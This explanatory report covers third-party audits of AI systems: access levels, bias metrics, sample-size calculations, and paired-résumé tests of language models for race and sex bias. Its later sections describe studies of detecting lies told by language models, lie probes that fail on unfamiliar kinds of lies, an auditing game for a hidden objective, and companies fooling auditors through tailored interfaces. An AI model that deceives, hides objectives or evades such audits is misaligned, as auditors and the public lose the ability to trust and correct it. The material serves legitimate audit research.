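# Third-party audits of AI systems: which harms they can find, what access they need, and whether they change company behaviour

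## What a third-party audit is and the kinds of access it can have

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination by people independent of the company that builds or deploys it. The auditors may be academics, journalists, non-profit groups or specialist firms. They choose a question, such as whether a hiring tool recommends fewer women than men for interview, and gather evidence from the system or the company's records. They then compare what they find with a standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own public statements.

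Companies use AI systems to rank job applicants, choose which posts and advertisements people see, and answer questions in conversation. The people affected rarely learn how the systems work. An applicant rejected by a screening tool sees her own result but not the thousands of other decisions that would reveal any pattern of unfairness.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks an audit can involve. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The paper is about the most capable general-purpose models, but the distinction also applies to a hiring tool. An auditor could verify a vendor's claim that the tool ignores applicants' ages, and could evaluate how older applicants fare.

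### Company tests, transparency reports and inspections

A company's own testers have the best view of a system, since they can open the model, read the training data and question the engineers. But they also answer to the people whose product they are criticising. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation campaigns. The paper adds that internal auditors tend to look for whatever worries customers and regulators. For example, a firm that sells policing software tests for problems that matter to police departments, while residents of the neighbourhoods where it is used may care about other problems.

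A transparency report is a company's published account of itself, and the company decides what to include. AI developers publish one kind, the "system card", with many of their major models. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that these cards often omitted the methods used in outside evaluations and sometimes did not name the evaluators.

A government inspection can use the same techniques as a third-party audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, treats the technical audit as one component of a regulator's inspection. But an inspector acts under a statute and can usually demand records and penalise a refusal, which an academic cannot do. Brundage and colleagues would still leave most auditing of advanced AI to private bodies, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Public agencies would accredit the auditors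 and punish negligent ones. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that conduct or promote such audits, which is relevant when weighing their preference.

Definitions also differ on whether an auditor hired by the company can be a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls such an auditor "external" and keeps "third-party" for those the company does not hire, such as journalists, non-profits and regulators. Raji and colleagues say that an independent body that takes on an audit for a company can be a third party. Their example is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. They consider the work of journalists and academics important, but say it is not conventionally an audit.

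The broad definition that opens this section covers both kinds, so readers have to check who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication for each audit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes many early "external" assessments as hybrids, in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto negative results.

### From housing testers to internet platforms

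Audits were used in housing before they were applied to software. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) reports that in the 1950s, community groups in the United States began sending pairs of people to ask about the same home and comparing how they were treated. The groups called these exercises "audits".

*What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes how paired testing works in research. Researchers recruit and train testers and draw a random sample of advertised homes. For each home, they pair a white tester with a minority tester and assign them equivalent incomes and households. Each tester contacts the agent separately, follows the same script, and records what happened without speaking to the other. Because the agent hears nearly the same story twice, any difference in treatment is due to discrimination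 or chance.

Chance can affect the results, since someone may have rented the flat between the two visits, or the agent may have been in a hurry. Many researchers therefore report a "net" measure: the share of tests in which the white tester fared better, minus the share in which the minority tester did. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran the first national study in 1977, in which 300 Black and 300 white testers completed 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas (*Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets*, 1979). Oh and Yinger report that in the 2012 national study, the net gap between white and Black homebuyers in the number of houses shown was 9 percentage points.

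Researchers also do this by letter and email, in what is called a "correspondence audit". They send employers or landlords equivalent applications under names that suggest different races, such as Emily and Lakisha. Researchers can assign names at random, unlike a human tester's race, so they don't have to worry that two testers differ in some way nobody noticed. However, they learn only how the employer or landlord first replies.

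*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. It opens with the example of SABRE, an airline reservation system that American Airlines owned. Travel agents noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was the reason for having the system. In 1984 US regulators required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

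Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would do for Google or YouTube, and described five ways to audit a platform:

- read its code;
- survey users about what they saw, or collect it from their browsers;
- send automated queries and record the answers, known as scraping;
- run simulated accounts, in which a script plays a particular kind of user;
- recruit people to act as testers.

They favoured human testers, largely for legal reasons. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, seemed to make automated testing a possible crime, whereas people paid by researchers to use a website would be ordinary users. The Supreme Court may have narrowed the Act in 2021, but researchers still fear it, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency.

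The housing studies measured how common discrimination was across a market and drew no conclusions about any single landlord, but an algorithm audit usually targets one company. Sandvig and colleagues expected that company to fight back.

### Audits as a form of transparency

Companies can't solve the problem of secrecy just by publishing how their systems work, because what they publish can be wrong. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman found that Google Health always came first in his searches for health terms, apparently because of hard-coded rules that Google had publicly said it would never use. Google changed its rankings after the publicity. Sandvig and colleagues point out that users had little chance of noticing, because the Google page may have served them as well as any other.

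Even accurately published code cannot fully show a system's effects, which also depend on its data. Reddit, the discussion site, published much of its ranking code, and expert programmers then disagreed in public about what one part of it did. They made progress by running data through it. Reddit also kept one portion secret so that spammers could not exploit it.

Cen and Alur make a similar point about X, formerly Twitter, which released the structure of its recommendation system without the trained parameters. Readers could learn from the release that about half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user did not follow, but not how the system would behave in a given case. Finding that out requires running the system on inputs and counting the outputs.

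Companies also have good reason to withhold some material, such as personal data, trade secrets or details of their security. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can read such material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, while giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. Financial auditors have long worked this way. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, the availability of information about a system, from auditability, the capacity for independent examination, which a system can have without being transparent.

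This arrangement moves the public's trust from the company to the auditor, and the auditor may not deserve it. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite Enron and Wirecard, two corporate collapses in which financial auditing failed. An audit also makes a system transparent only on the question the auditor asked, so a company can mislead people by overstating what a sound result shows. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties group's test method. As Raji and colleagues note, accuracy had no bearing on the lawsuits over how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces.

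### Four kinds of access, with one hiring tool

How much an auditor can learn depends on what the company or the product's design lets them see. Suppose a tool scores applicants from 0 to 1 based on their résumés and recommends an interview for everyone who scores at least 0.5.

An auditor with black-box access can only submit résumés and read the recommendations, but that is enough to repeat the Emily and Lakisha experiment thousands of times in an afternoon. Cen and Alur compare this kind of testing to crash-testing a car. Anyone can have this access to a public chatbot, but a hiring tool can usually be reached only through an employer's application form, so an outsider may need help to start testing it.

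Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, in this case the score behind each recommendation. Suppose changing the name on a résumé lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 but leaves the recommendation the same. A grey-box auditor would see a large penalty that a black-box auditor would miss. The same penalty will get weaker applicants rejected.

White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing a résumé), and retrain the model to see what changes. An auditor might look for an internal signal that tracks an applicant's sex, even though no résumé states it, and test whether the score depends on that signal. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while undesirable biases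 remain in its underlying reasoning.

Documentation access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers training data, code, logs, internal test results and conversations with staff. With it, the auditor might discover that the tool was trained on ten years of decisions by managers who hired mostly men, or that the vendor had measured the gap and released the tool anyway. It is a separate kind of access rather than a fourth level, because an auditor can have all of the model's weights and still not know what the vendor knew.

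| Access | What the auditor sees in the hiring tool | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Résumés in, recommendations out | Does changing the name change the recommendation? |
| Grey-box | Also the score behind each recommendation | How large is the penalty, even where the recommendation stays the same? |
| White-box | The model's weights and activations | Does the score depend on a hidden signal for sex? |
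| Documentation | Training data, code, logs, internal tests, staff | Where did the gap come from, and who knew? |

Papers use the access labels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes some retraining as grey-box access, and the glossary in Brundage and colleagues classes access to training data as white-box. A list of what the auditors handled is therefore more informative than the label on the audit.

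According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of the leading AI models had only black-box access at the end of 2025. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes testing through external interfaces as still the norm in September 2026, although a few embedded evaluators have begun to work inside companies with nearly the same access as staff. Whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit is still disputed.

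### Three harms and the question each one poses

An audit for unfair bias checks whether a system treats groups differently. NTIA suggests that the auditor may need only the system's inputs and outputs, provided the auditor knows which group each applicant belongs to or can signal the group in a test.

An intellectual property audit checks whether somebody copied protected work. If a chatbot reproduces a page of a novel, the novel's text was almost certainly in its training data. If it doesn't, the text may still have been there, because a model can train on a book and never reproduce it. Inspecting the training data would settle the question, and some people who submitted comments to NTIA wanted creators to have a right to request access to datasets to look for their works.

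An audit for disinformation may examine false claims that a chatbot produces, or those that other people wrote and a social media platform spreads. An auditor can study the chatbot by asking it questions and checking the replies, but to study the platform, the auditor needs to know what it showed to whom. Strictly speaking, disinformation also implies an intention to deceive. Black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions, as Cen and Alur stress, so in practice auditors measure how often false claims appear and how far they spread.

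### Measuring a gap between groups

Three simple measures are common in bias audits. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and the hiring tool recommends 300 from group A and 240 from group B.

A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the system selects, here 30% for A and 24% for B. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so B's is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, here 6 percentage points, or between their average scores when the outcome is a score instead of a yes or no.

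The ratio and the gap can give very different impressions of the same tool:

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Demographic parity gap | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 6 points | 0.93 |
| 30% | 24% | 6 points | 0.80 |
| 8% | 2% | 6 points | 0.25 |

In the last row a member of group A is four times as likely to get an interview, and the gap has not moved.

Unlike a paired test, these measures don't take account of qualifications, so the two methods can give different results. Suppose the tool rejects everyone with a two-year break in employment. Two résumés that differ only in the name will always get the same result, so the tool passes a paired test. But if more women than men have taken such breaks, it may still select far fewer women. The National Academies' *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* similarly notes that paired testing of landlords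 cannot detect the harm that a uniformly applied policy does to one group.

Auditors with the same data can disagree about which measure to use. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending in both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues found support for both claims, depending on which definition of fairness they tested.

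### From a measurement to a legal finding

Under the US "four-fifths rule", a guideline for employers, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. A lower ratio would not automatically mean that the employer had broken the law, because an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity. Even a ratio of 0.95 does not rule out illegal discrimination, because much of US law depends on intent, which selection rates do not measure. A manager who deliberately rejects one applicant because of her race may have broken the law whatever the averages are.

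In housing, Turner and James distinguish research testing, which needs representative samples and identical procedures, from enforcement testing, which documents one encounter in enough detail to win a case. Contracts for HUD's recent research studies barred anyone from using results about a specific housing provider as evidence in litigation, but officials could use them to decide where to send enforcement testers.

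An audit can also find the other two harms without showing that anyone broke the law. A word-for-word match shows that a model has reproduced a text, but whether that infringes copyright depends on facts such as whether the work is still in copyright, whether the developer had a licence, and whether an exception such as fair use applies. Most false statements are lawful, and so are most decisions to recommend them. Sandvig and colleagues thought the public might need to know about an algorithm's effects even where nobody had committed an offence.

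Cen and Alur propose connecting the statistics to the law by having the auditor start from a presumption, such as that the hiring tool is fair, and ask whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. The presumption determines which side bears the burden of proof. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 6 points is very unlikely to be luck. With 50 in each, the same rates mean 15 interviews against 12, which is too little evidence to show that the tool is either fair or unfair, so the audit's result depends on which of the two the auditor had to prove.

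## Theory and simulation: how much access, data and computing power an audit needs

An auditor who tests a hiring tool on a sample of applicants will measure a slightly different gap each time, because the sample changes. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% margin of error. If the auditor repeated the test many times with fresh samples, the measured gap would land within the margin of the true gap about 95% of the time. For two selection rates p₁ and p₂, with n independent test cases in each group, the margin is approximately

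margin = 1.96 × √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n )

Suppose, as before, that the tool selects 30% of group A and 24% of group B. The two terms in square brackets are 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824, which add up to 0.3924. To measure the gap to within 3 percentage points, the auditor sets the margin to 0.03 and solves for n:

n = 0.3924 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 1,675

That is 1,675 test cases in each group, or 3,350 in total. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

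| Test cases per group | 95% margin | Chance of detecting the 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 points | about 10% |
| 420 | 6 points | about 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | about 86% |
| 1,675 | 3 points | about 98% |
| 15,100 | 1 point | almost 100% |

Here, an audit "detects" a gap if the measured gap is larger than its margin of error, so the auditor can rule out a gap of zero. An audit with 50 cases per group would miss the gap about nine times in ten, even though the tool favours group A. Readers can therefore learn little from a report of "no significant difference" unless it also gives the sample size.

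An auditor who can run a paired test, changing only the name on each résumé, may need far fewer cases, because differences between applicants cancel out. Suppose the tool favours the group A name in 8% of pairs and the group B name in 2%, and treats both names alike in the rest. The gap is again 6 points, but about 410 pairs are enough for a margin of 3 points. A paired test still can't detect harm from a uniform rule.

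The formula also accounts only for random sampling error. If the test cases don't resemble the people who use the system, a larger sample only narrows the margin of error around a wrong estimate. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors, each with cases from a different part of the population, query the same model and pool their results. The demographic parity gap depends only on totals, so the auditors can share those without revealing individual cases.

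### Choosing queries adaptively

Queries cost money, and companies often limit how many an outsider can send. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of queries needed by using earlier answers to choose the next query.

Their method measures a gap in accuracy instead of a gap in selection rates, using a score called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a filter that scores online comments for toxicity, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means the filter always ranks such pairs correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The fairness gap is the difference between the filter's AUROC on comments about one group and its AUROC on comments about another.

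The audit then goes in rounds:

1. The auditor starts with a large pool of cases whose correct answers and groups she already knows, and sends a small mixed batch to the system.
2. She trains two small stand-in models, both of which must roughly reproduce the system's answers so far. One has the largest fairness gap those answers allow, and the other has the smallest.
3. The true gap should lie somewhere between the two, so the distance between them measures how uncertain she still is.
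4. She sends the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, since those answers will narrow the range fastest, and repeats.

Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random but keeps the groups in proportion. They tested both methods on a comment filter and on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

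| System | Target error in AUROC gap | Adaptive queries | Stratified random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment filter | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Comment filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold reduction in queries in the top row comes from a filter in which the researchers had planted a large bias. The figure is also rough, because the estimate for random sampling had a confidence interval of 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, is the more realistic test, and there the reduction was about fivefold at the strict target. The looser target of 0.05 means little for this model, because its true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045 and an auditor could have met the target by guessing zero without sending any queries.

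Adaptive auditing also replaces one expense with another, because the auditor ends up paying for the computing needed to retrain the stand-ins in every round. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this expense conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with little money. The range between the stand-ins is also less reliable when they are built very differently from the audited system, as they were for GPT-4.1-mini. In that test, the adaptive method did worse than random sampling for about the first 100 queries.

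### The dispute over black-box access

All of these calculations concern averages, which black-box queries measure well. Rare failures are much harder to find. If a system fails on one input in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 random queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If only a particular phrase triggers the failure, random queries may never find it.

This is a large part of why Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient. Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can rule out a failure without further assumptions. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses affect what they find. With only black-box access, auditors also can't test a model separately from the filters a company has placed around it.

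White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for problems. They can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use the result to look for inputs that make the system fail. They can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether it still has a harmful ability that its developer tried to remove.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor could hold many conversations as a conservative and as a liberal, and finding no difference would be some evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this. A white-box auditor could check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding none would be stronger evidence, because the model would have nothing to tailor its answers to. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading activations are imperfect,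 so the auditor's tool may have missed a trace that was there.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, for several reasons. People can dispute what an internal signal means, but not that the system produced a given output. The company doesn't have to reveal its code or data. The same test works on differently built systems and still works after the company retrains its model, so auditors can repeat it cheaply. They can also run it before release, on situations that haven't happened yet.

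Cen and Alur don't think this minimum is always enough. Their proposal to treat each audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption, also helps to decide what else the auditor needs. Once a regulator has set the presumption and how often the audit may wrongly accuse or wrongly clear a company, the auditor can use statistics to calculate the evidence required. Cen and Alur argue that in many cases this will be much less than access to everything the developer has.

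Hartmann and colleagues are wary of such a test's pass-or-fail verdict, because with few queries the verdict depends heavily on the chosen threshold. They would instead report the range of plausible gaps and declare a violation only if the whole range lies beyond the legal limit.

Companies have an interest in this dispute. While lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues report this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

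### Varying access, data and computing power together

Both sides argued mostly from principle and from studies of individual techniques. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each resource contributes. Cen also co-wrote the paper that proposes black-box access as the minimum.

Their simulated auditor is a small neural network, called a probe. It receives whatever the auditor can see of the audited model and produces a finding, such as an estimate of the fairness gap. The researchers already know the right answer, so they can score the finding. They then vary three things:

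- access, starting with the model's output, then adding its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers one at a time;
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts;
- computing power, which they represent by the number of parameters in the probe.

Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. The researchers added them starting from the output, so "one hidden layer" means the one nearest the output. They trained probes 64 times for each combination of resources, with different random starting points and data, on three tasks.

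| | Estimating a fairness gap | Spotting a manipulated answer | Spotting a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 large language models |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

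If two different combinations of access, data and computing power give equally good audits, an auditor can substitute one resource for another. For example, if a company refuses to give an auditor access to a model's hidden layers, the auditor could ask for more queries instead.

### Fairness gaps: queries count for more than access

In the first task, each classifier made a yes-or-no decision from five numbers, one of which recorded the person's group. Goyal and colleagues trained the classifiers on artificial data and pushed some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. They used 1,155 of the classifiers to train the probe and tested it on 253 others.

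With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Having access to every hidden layer, rather than just the decision, cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

The reason is that the outputs already contain all the information needed to calculate a demographic parity gap. This supports Cen and Alur for this kind of measurement. It doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, who objected that a system can pass such tests and still reason in a biased way.

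The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to real audits. A hiring tool reads pages of text instead of five numbers, and no auditor has a thousand similar tools with known gaps on which to train a probe. The experiment also stopped at 100 queries, or 50 per group. By the formula above, that leaves a margin of 17 points for the hiring tool, so extra queries were bound to help. An auditor with thousands of queries could measure the gap by counting outcomes, and access to hidden layers would help even less.

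The published curves also show the best of the 64 runs, picked by its score on the test data, so they somewhat overstate how well an auditor would usually do. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a cleverer method might achieve more with the same resources.

### Lies: one hidden layer helps, until the lies change

The third task used real language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). All four have downloadable weights, so the researchers could read their hidden layers. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie.

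In the main test, a user asked whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", was true. A separate instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the question and the reply but never to the instruction.

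Here access mattered most, but only up to a point. The first hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each later one added 0.01 or less. More data could partly make up for missing access:

| Transcripts | Hidden layers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

Making the probe 25 times larger never raised its score by more than 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. The benefit of access also depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule based on tests of one model might be wrong for another.

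Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lie absent from their training data. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had announced a harmful purpose. In the second, it gave such a user a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, it made false claims about its own character. With full access and all the training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the second kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

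More training data sometimes made lie detection worse. For probes with access to hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 training transcripts lowered the average AUROC on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lied for another reason. Llama's results fit this explanation, because its probe's AUROC fell least on the false self-descriptions, where some of the models had also been told to lie.

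These results support Casper and colleagues' view that seeing inside a model helps an auditor, but they also weaken the idea that white-box access gives strong assurance. The near-perfect score depended on the auditor having examples of the kind of lie she was looking for, and an auditor of a deployed chatbot usually won't know what kind to look for. The experiment also didn't test retraining the model or reading the developer's documents, two kinds of access that Casper and colleagues value highly.

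A 2025 experiment with human auditors bears on that second kind. Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which made the difference. One team's failure also doesn't prove that the task was impossible with queries alone. Goyal and colleagues cite another study, in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that didn't.

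### When the company controls the answers

Everything so far assumes the auditor is testing the same system that the public uses. A company that knows it is under audit could give the auditor different answers to make its system look fairer than it is in use, which researchers call fairwashing.

The second task in Goyal and colleagues' study tested whether an auditor could tell a model's genuine response to an input from its response to some other input. The probe received equal numbers of each. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no decision had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, and neither more queries nor a larger probe helped. On average across all amounts of data and probe sizes, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retains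 details of the input that later layers discard. For auditors who saw more than the decision, more data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

Those gains bring the average to only about 0.7, and the classifiers were again small and artificial. The experiment also used real internal numbers from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that inventing the numbers would be harder for a company, but they did not test this.

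Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, explain why outputs alone are weak evidence of fairness. If a platform builds a special interface for auditors and the auditor has no other source, answers that meet the fairness standard show only that the interface meets it. More queries would measure the interface more precisely, but they couldn't show that ordinary users get the same treatment, because a platform that treats its users unfairly could give auditors the same answers as a fair one.

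The paper cites a real case from the 2024 European Parliament elections, when researchers found large discrepancies between the data TikTok supplied through its official research interface and what its public site showed. Such discrepancies can come from a technical fault as easily as from deceit, but the researchers could only notice them because they could compare the official data with the public site.

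*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who checks a system's answers against labelled cases the auditor has collected. If a company alters its answers to look fair, some of them will become wrong, and the auditor may notice more mistakes than a competent system should make. The labelled cases have to stay private, because a company that knew them could choose answers that looked both fair and accurate.

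This works less well on harder tasks. When honest systems get 10% to 20% of cases wrong, as they did in some of this 2025 paper's tests, a company can pass off altered answers as ordinary mistakes. The researchers simulated audits of 100 to 5,000 cases, using photographs of celebrities and US census records. In the easiest of the four tests, judging whether a face was smiling, the amount of unfairness a company could hide shrank towards zero as the audit grew. In the other three, a company could still hide some unfairness however many cases the auditor used.

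A second source of data can help even if it is imperfect. The current version of the 2023 paper proposes comparing the audit interface with a source the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as the pages ordinary users see. For a hiring tool, the audit interface might have a field for the applicant's sex, while the public application form has only a name, so the auditor would have to guess sex from first names and would sometimes be wrong.

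The comparison still works if the auditor knows how common those errors are. In the paper's simulation, a simple rule based on French first names was right 94.2% of the time. An honest platform should therefore produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and a number well above that suggests manipulation.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on a simulated income predictor heavily biased against women, with an impact ratio of 0.24. They assumed that the platform altered just enough of its answers to pass the four-fifths rule. An auditor who relied on the audit interface alone concluded that the platform was fair. An auditor who used 127 of her 750 queries for comparisons detected the manipulation 70% of the time. With about 340 comparisons she detected it every time, but had fewer queries left to measure the bias.

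The method requires the auditor to get her error rate from independent sources such as a census, because a company that supplied the figure could overstate it enough to make the mismatches look normal. The company must also be unable to tell the auditor's visits to the public site from anyone else's. If both conditions hold, the auditor can judge separately whether the system is unfair and whether the company misrepresented it. The paper argues that unfairness and misrepresentation call for different legal responses.

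## Controlled tests for unfair bias

Auditors test for unfair bias with three main designs.

| Design | What the auditor compares | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | A system's answers to applications that differ only in a sign of race, sex or another group | A way to submit applications and read the answers |
| Paired advertisements | The people to whom a platform shows two different ads | An advertiser's account, a budget and often a list of people whose race or sex the auditor knows |
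| Case records | A system's predictions about real people, and what later happened to them | An institution's records |

Auditors need only black-box access to run tests with paired inputs or paired advertisements, so they can often do so without the company's help. To study case records, they need documentation access, which usually requires the institution's agreement.

### Paired résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a correspondence audit on 14 language models instead of human recruiters:

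1. They collected 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs.
2. For each posting, they invented four candidates, each with an education, a work history and an age.
3. They made two copies of each candidate, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. This gave 24,024 pairs.
4. They sent each copy to the model separately, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
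5. They counted the pairs in which the two copies got different answers.

If names made no difference, those pairs would split about evenly. Call the number that favoured the white name b and the number that favoured the Black name c. As in the housing studies, the net gap is b − c divided by the number of pairs. A standard check called McNemar's test shows whether it could be luck:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

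Chance alone produces a χ² above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap was 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names, and χ² was about 186. Gao and colleagues note that a 2022 field experiment at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

Of the 13 newer models, seven favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the other six showed no statistically significant gap after a correction for the number of models tested. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most newer models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

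Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct older biases caused the reversal. Their test can't confirm this, because it shows only that the name changed the answer. They also tested only one model released before 2024.

The test doesn't show how common such bias is in real hiring either, since employers may use other models and other instructions. According to Gao and colleagues, a US federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Testing a general-purpose language model can't show whether tools like these discriminate, because a vendor's product has its own instructions, data and filters.

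### Adding realistic details

Gao and colleagues told the models almost nothing about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts more like those a company would write. In their initial simple paired tests, which included an instruction not to discriminate, leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias.

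They then added the name of a real company, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, even though they had kept the instruction not to discriminate. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

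Removing names did not eliminate the bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or not (Georgetown or Emory). The models again treated the two groups of résumés differently. When asked to explain their decisions, they gave neutral-sounding reasons, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the bias.

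Karvonen and Marks also used white-box access to models with downloadable weights. They found the activation patterns that tracked race and sex, and set them to a neutral midpoint while the model read each résumé. The gap fell below 2.5 points in every test. This is evidence that the models' internal signals for race and sex caused the gap, which black-box testing could not have shown.

### Changing the question

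Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reached a very different result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a clear demographic gap after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

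This doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, without the kind of detail that had brought out the bias, and only 12 basic profiles in each field. The newer models may be fairer, or the prompts may have been too bare to reveal a problem.

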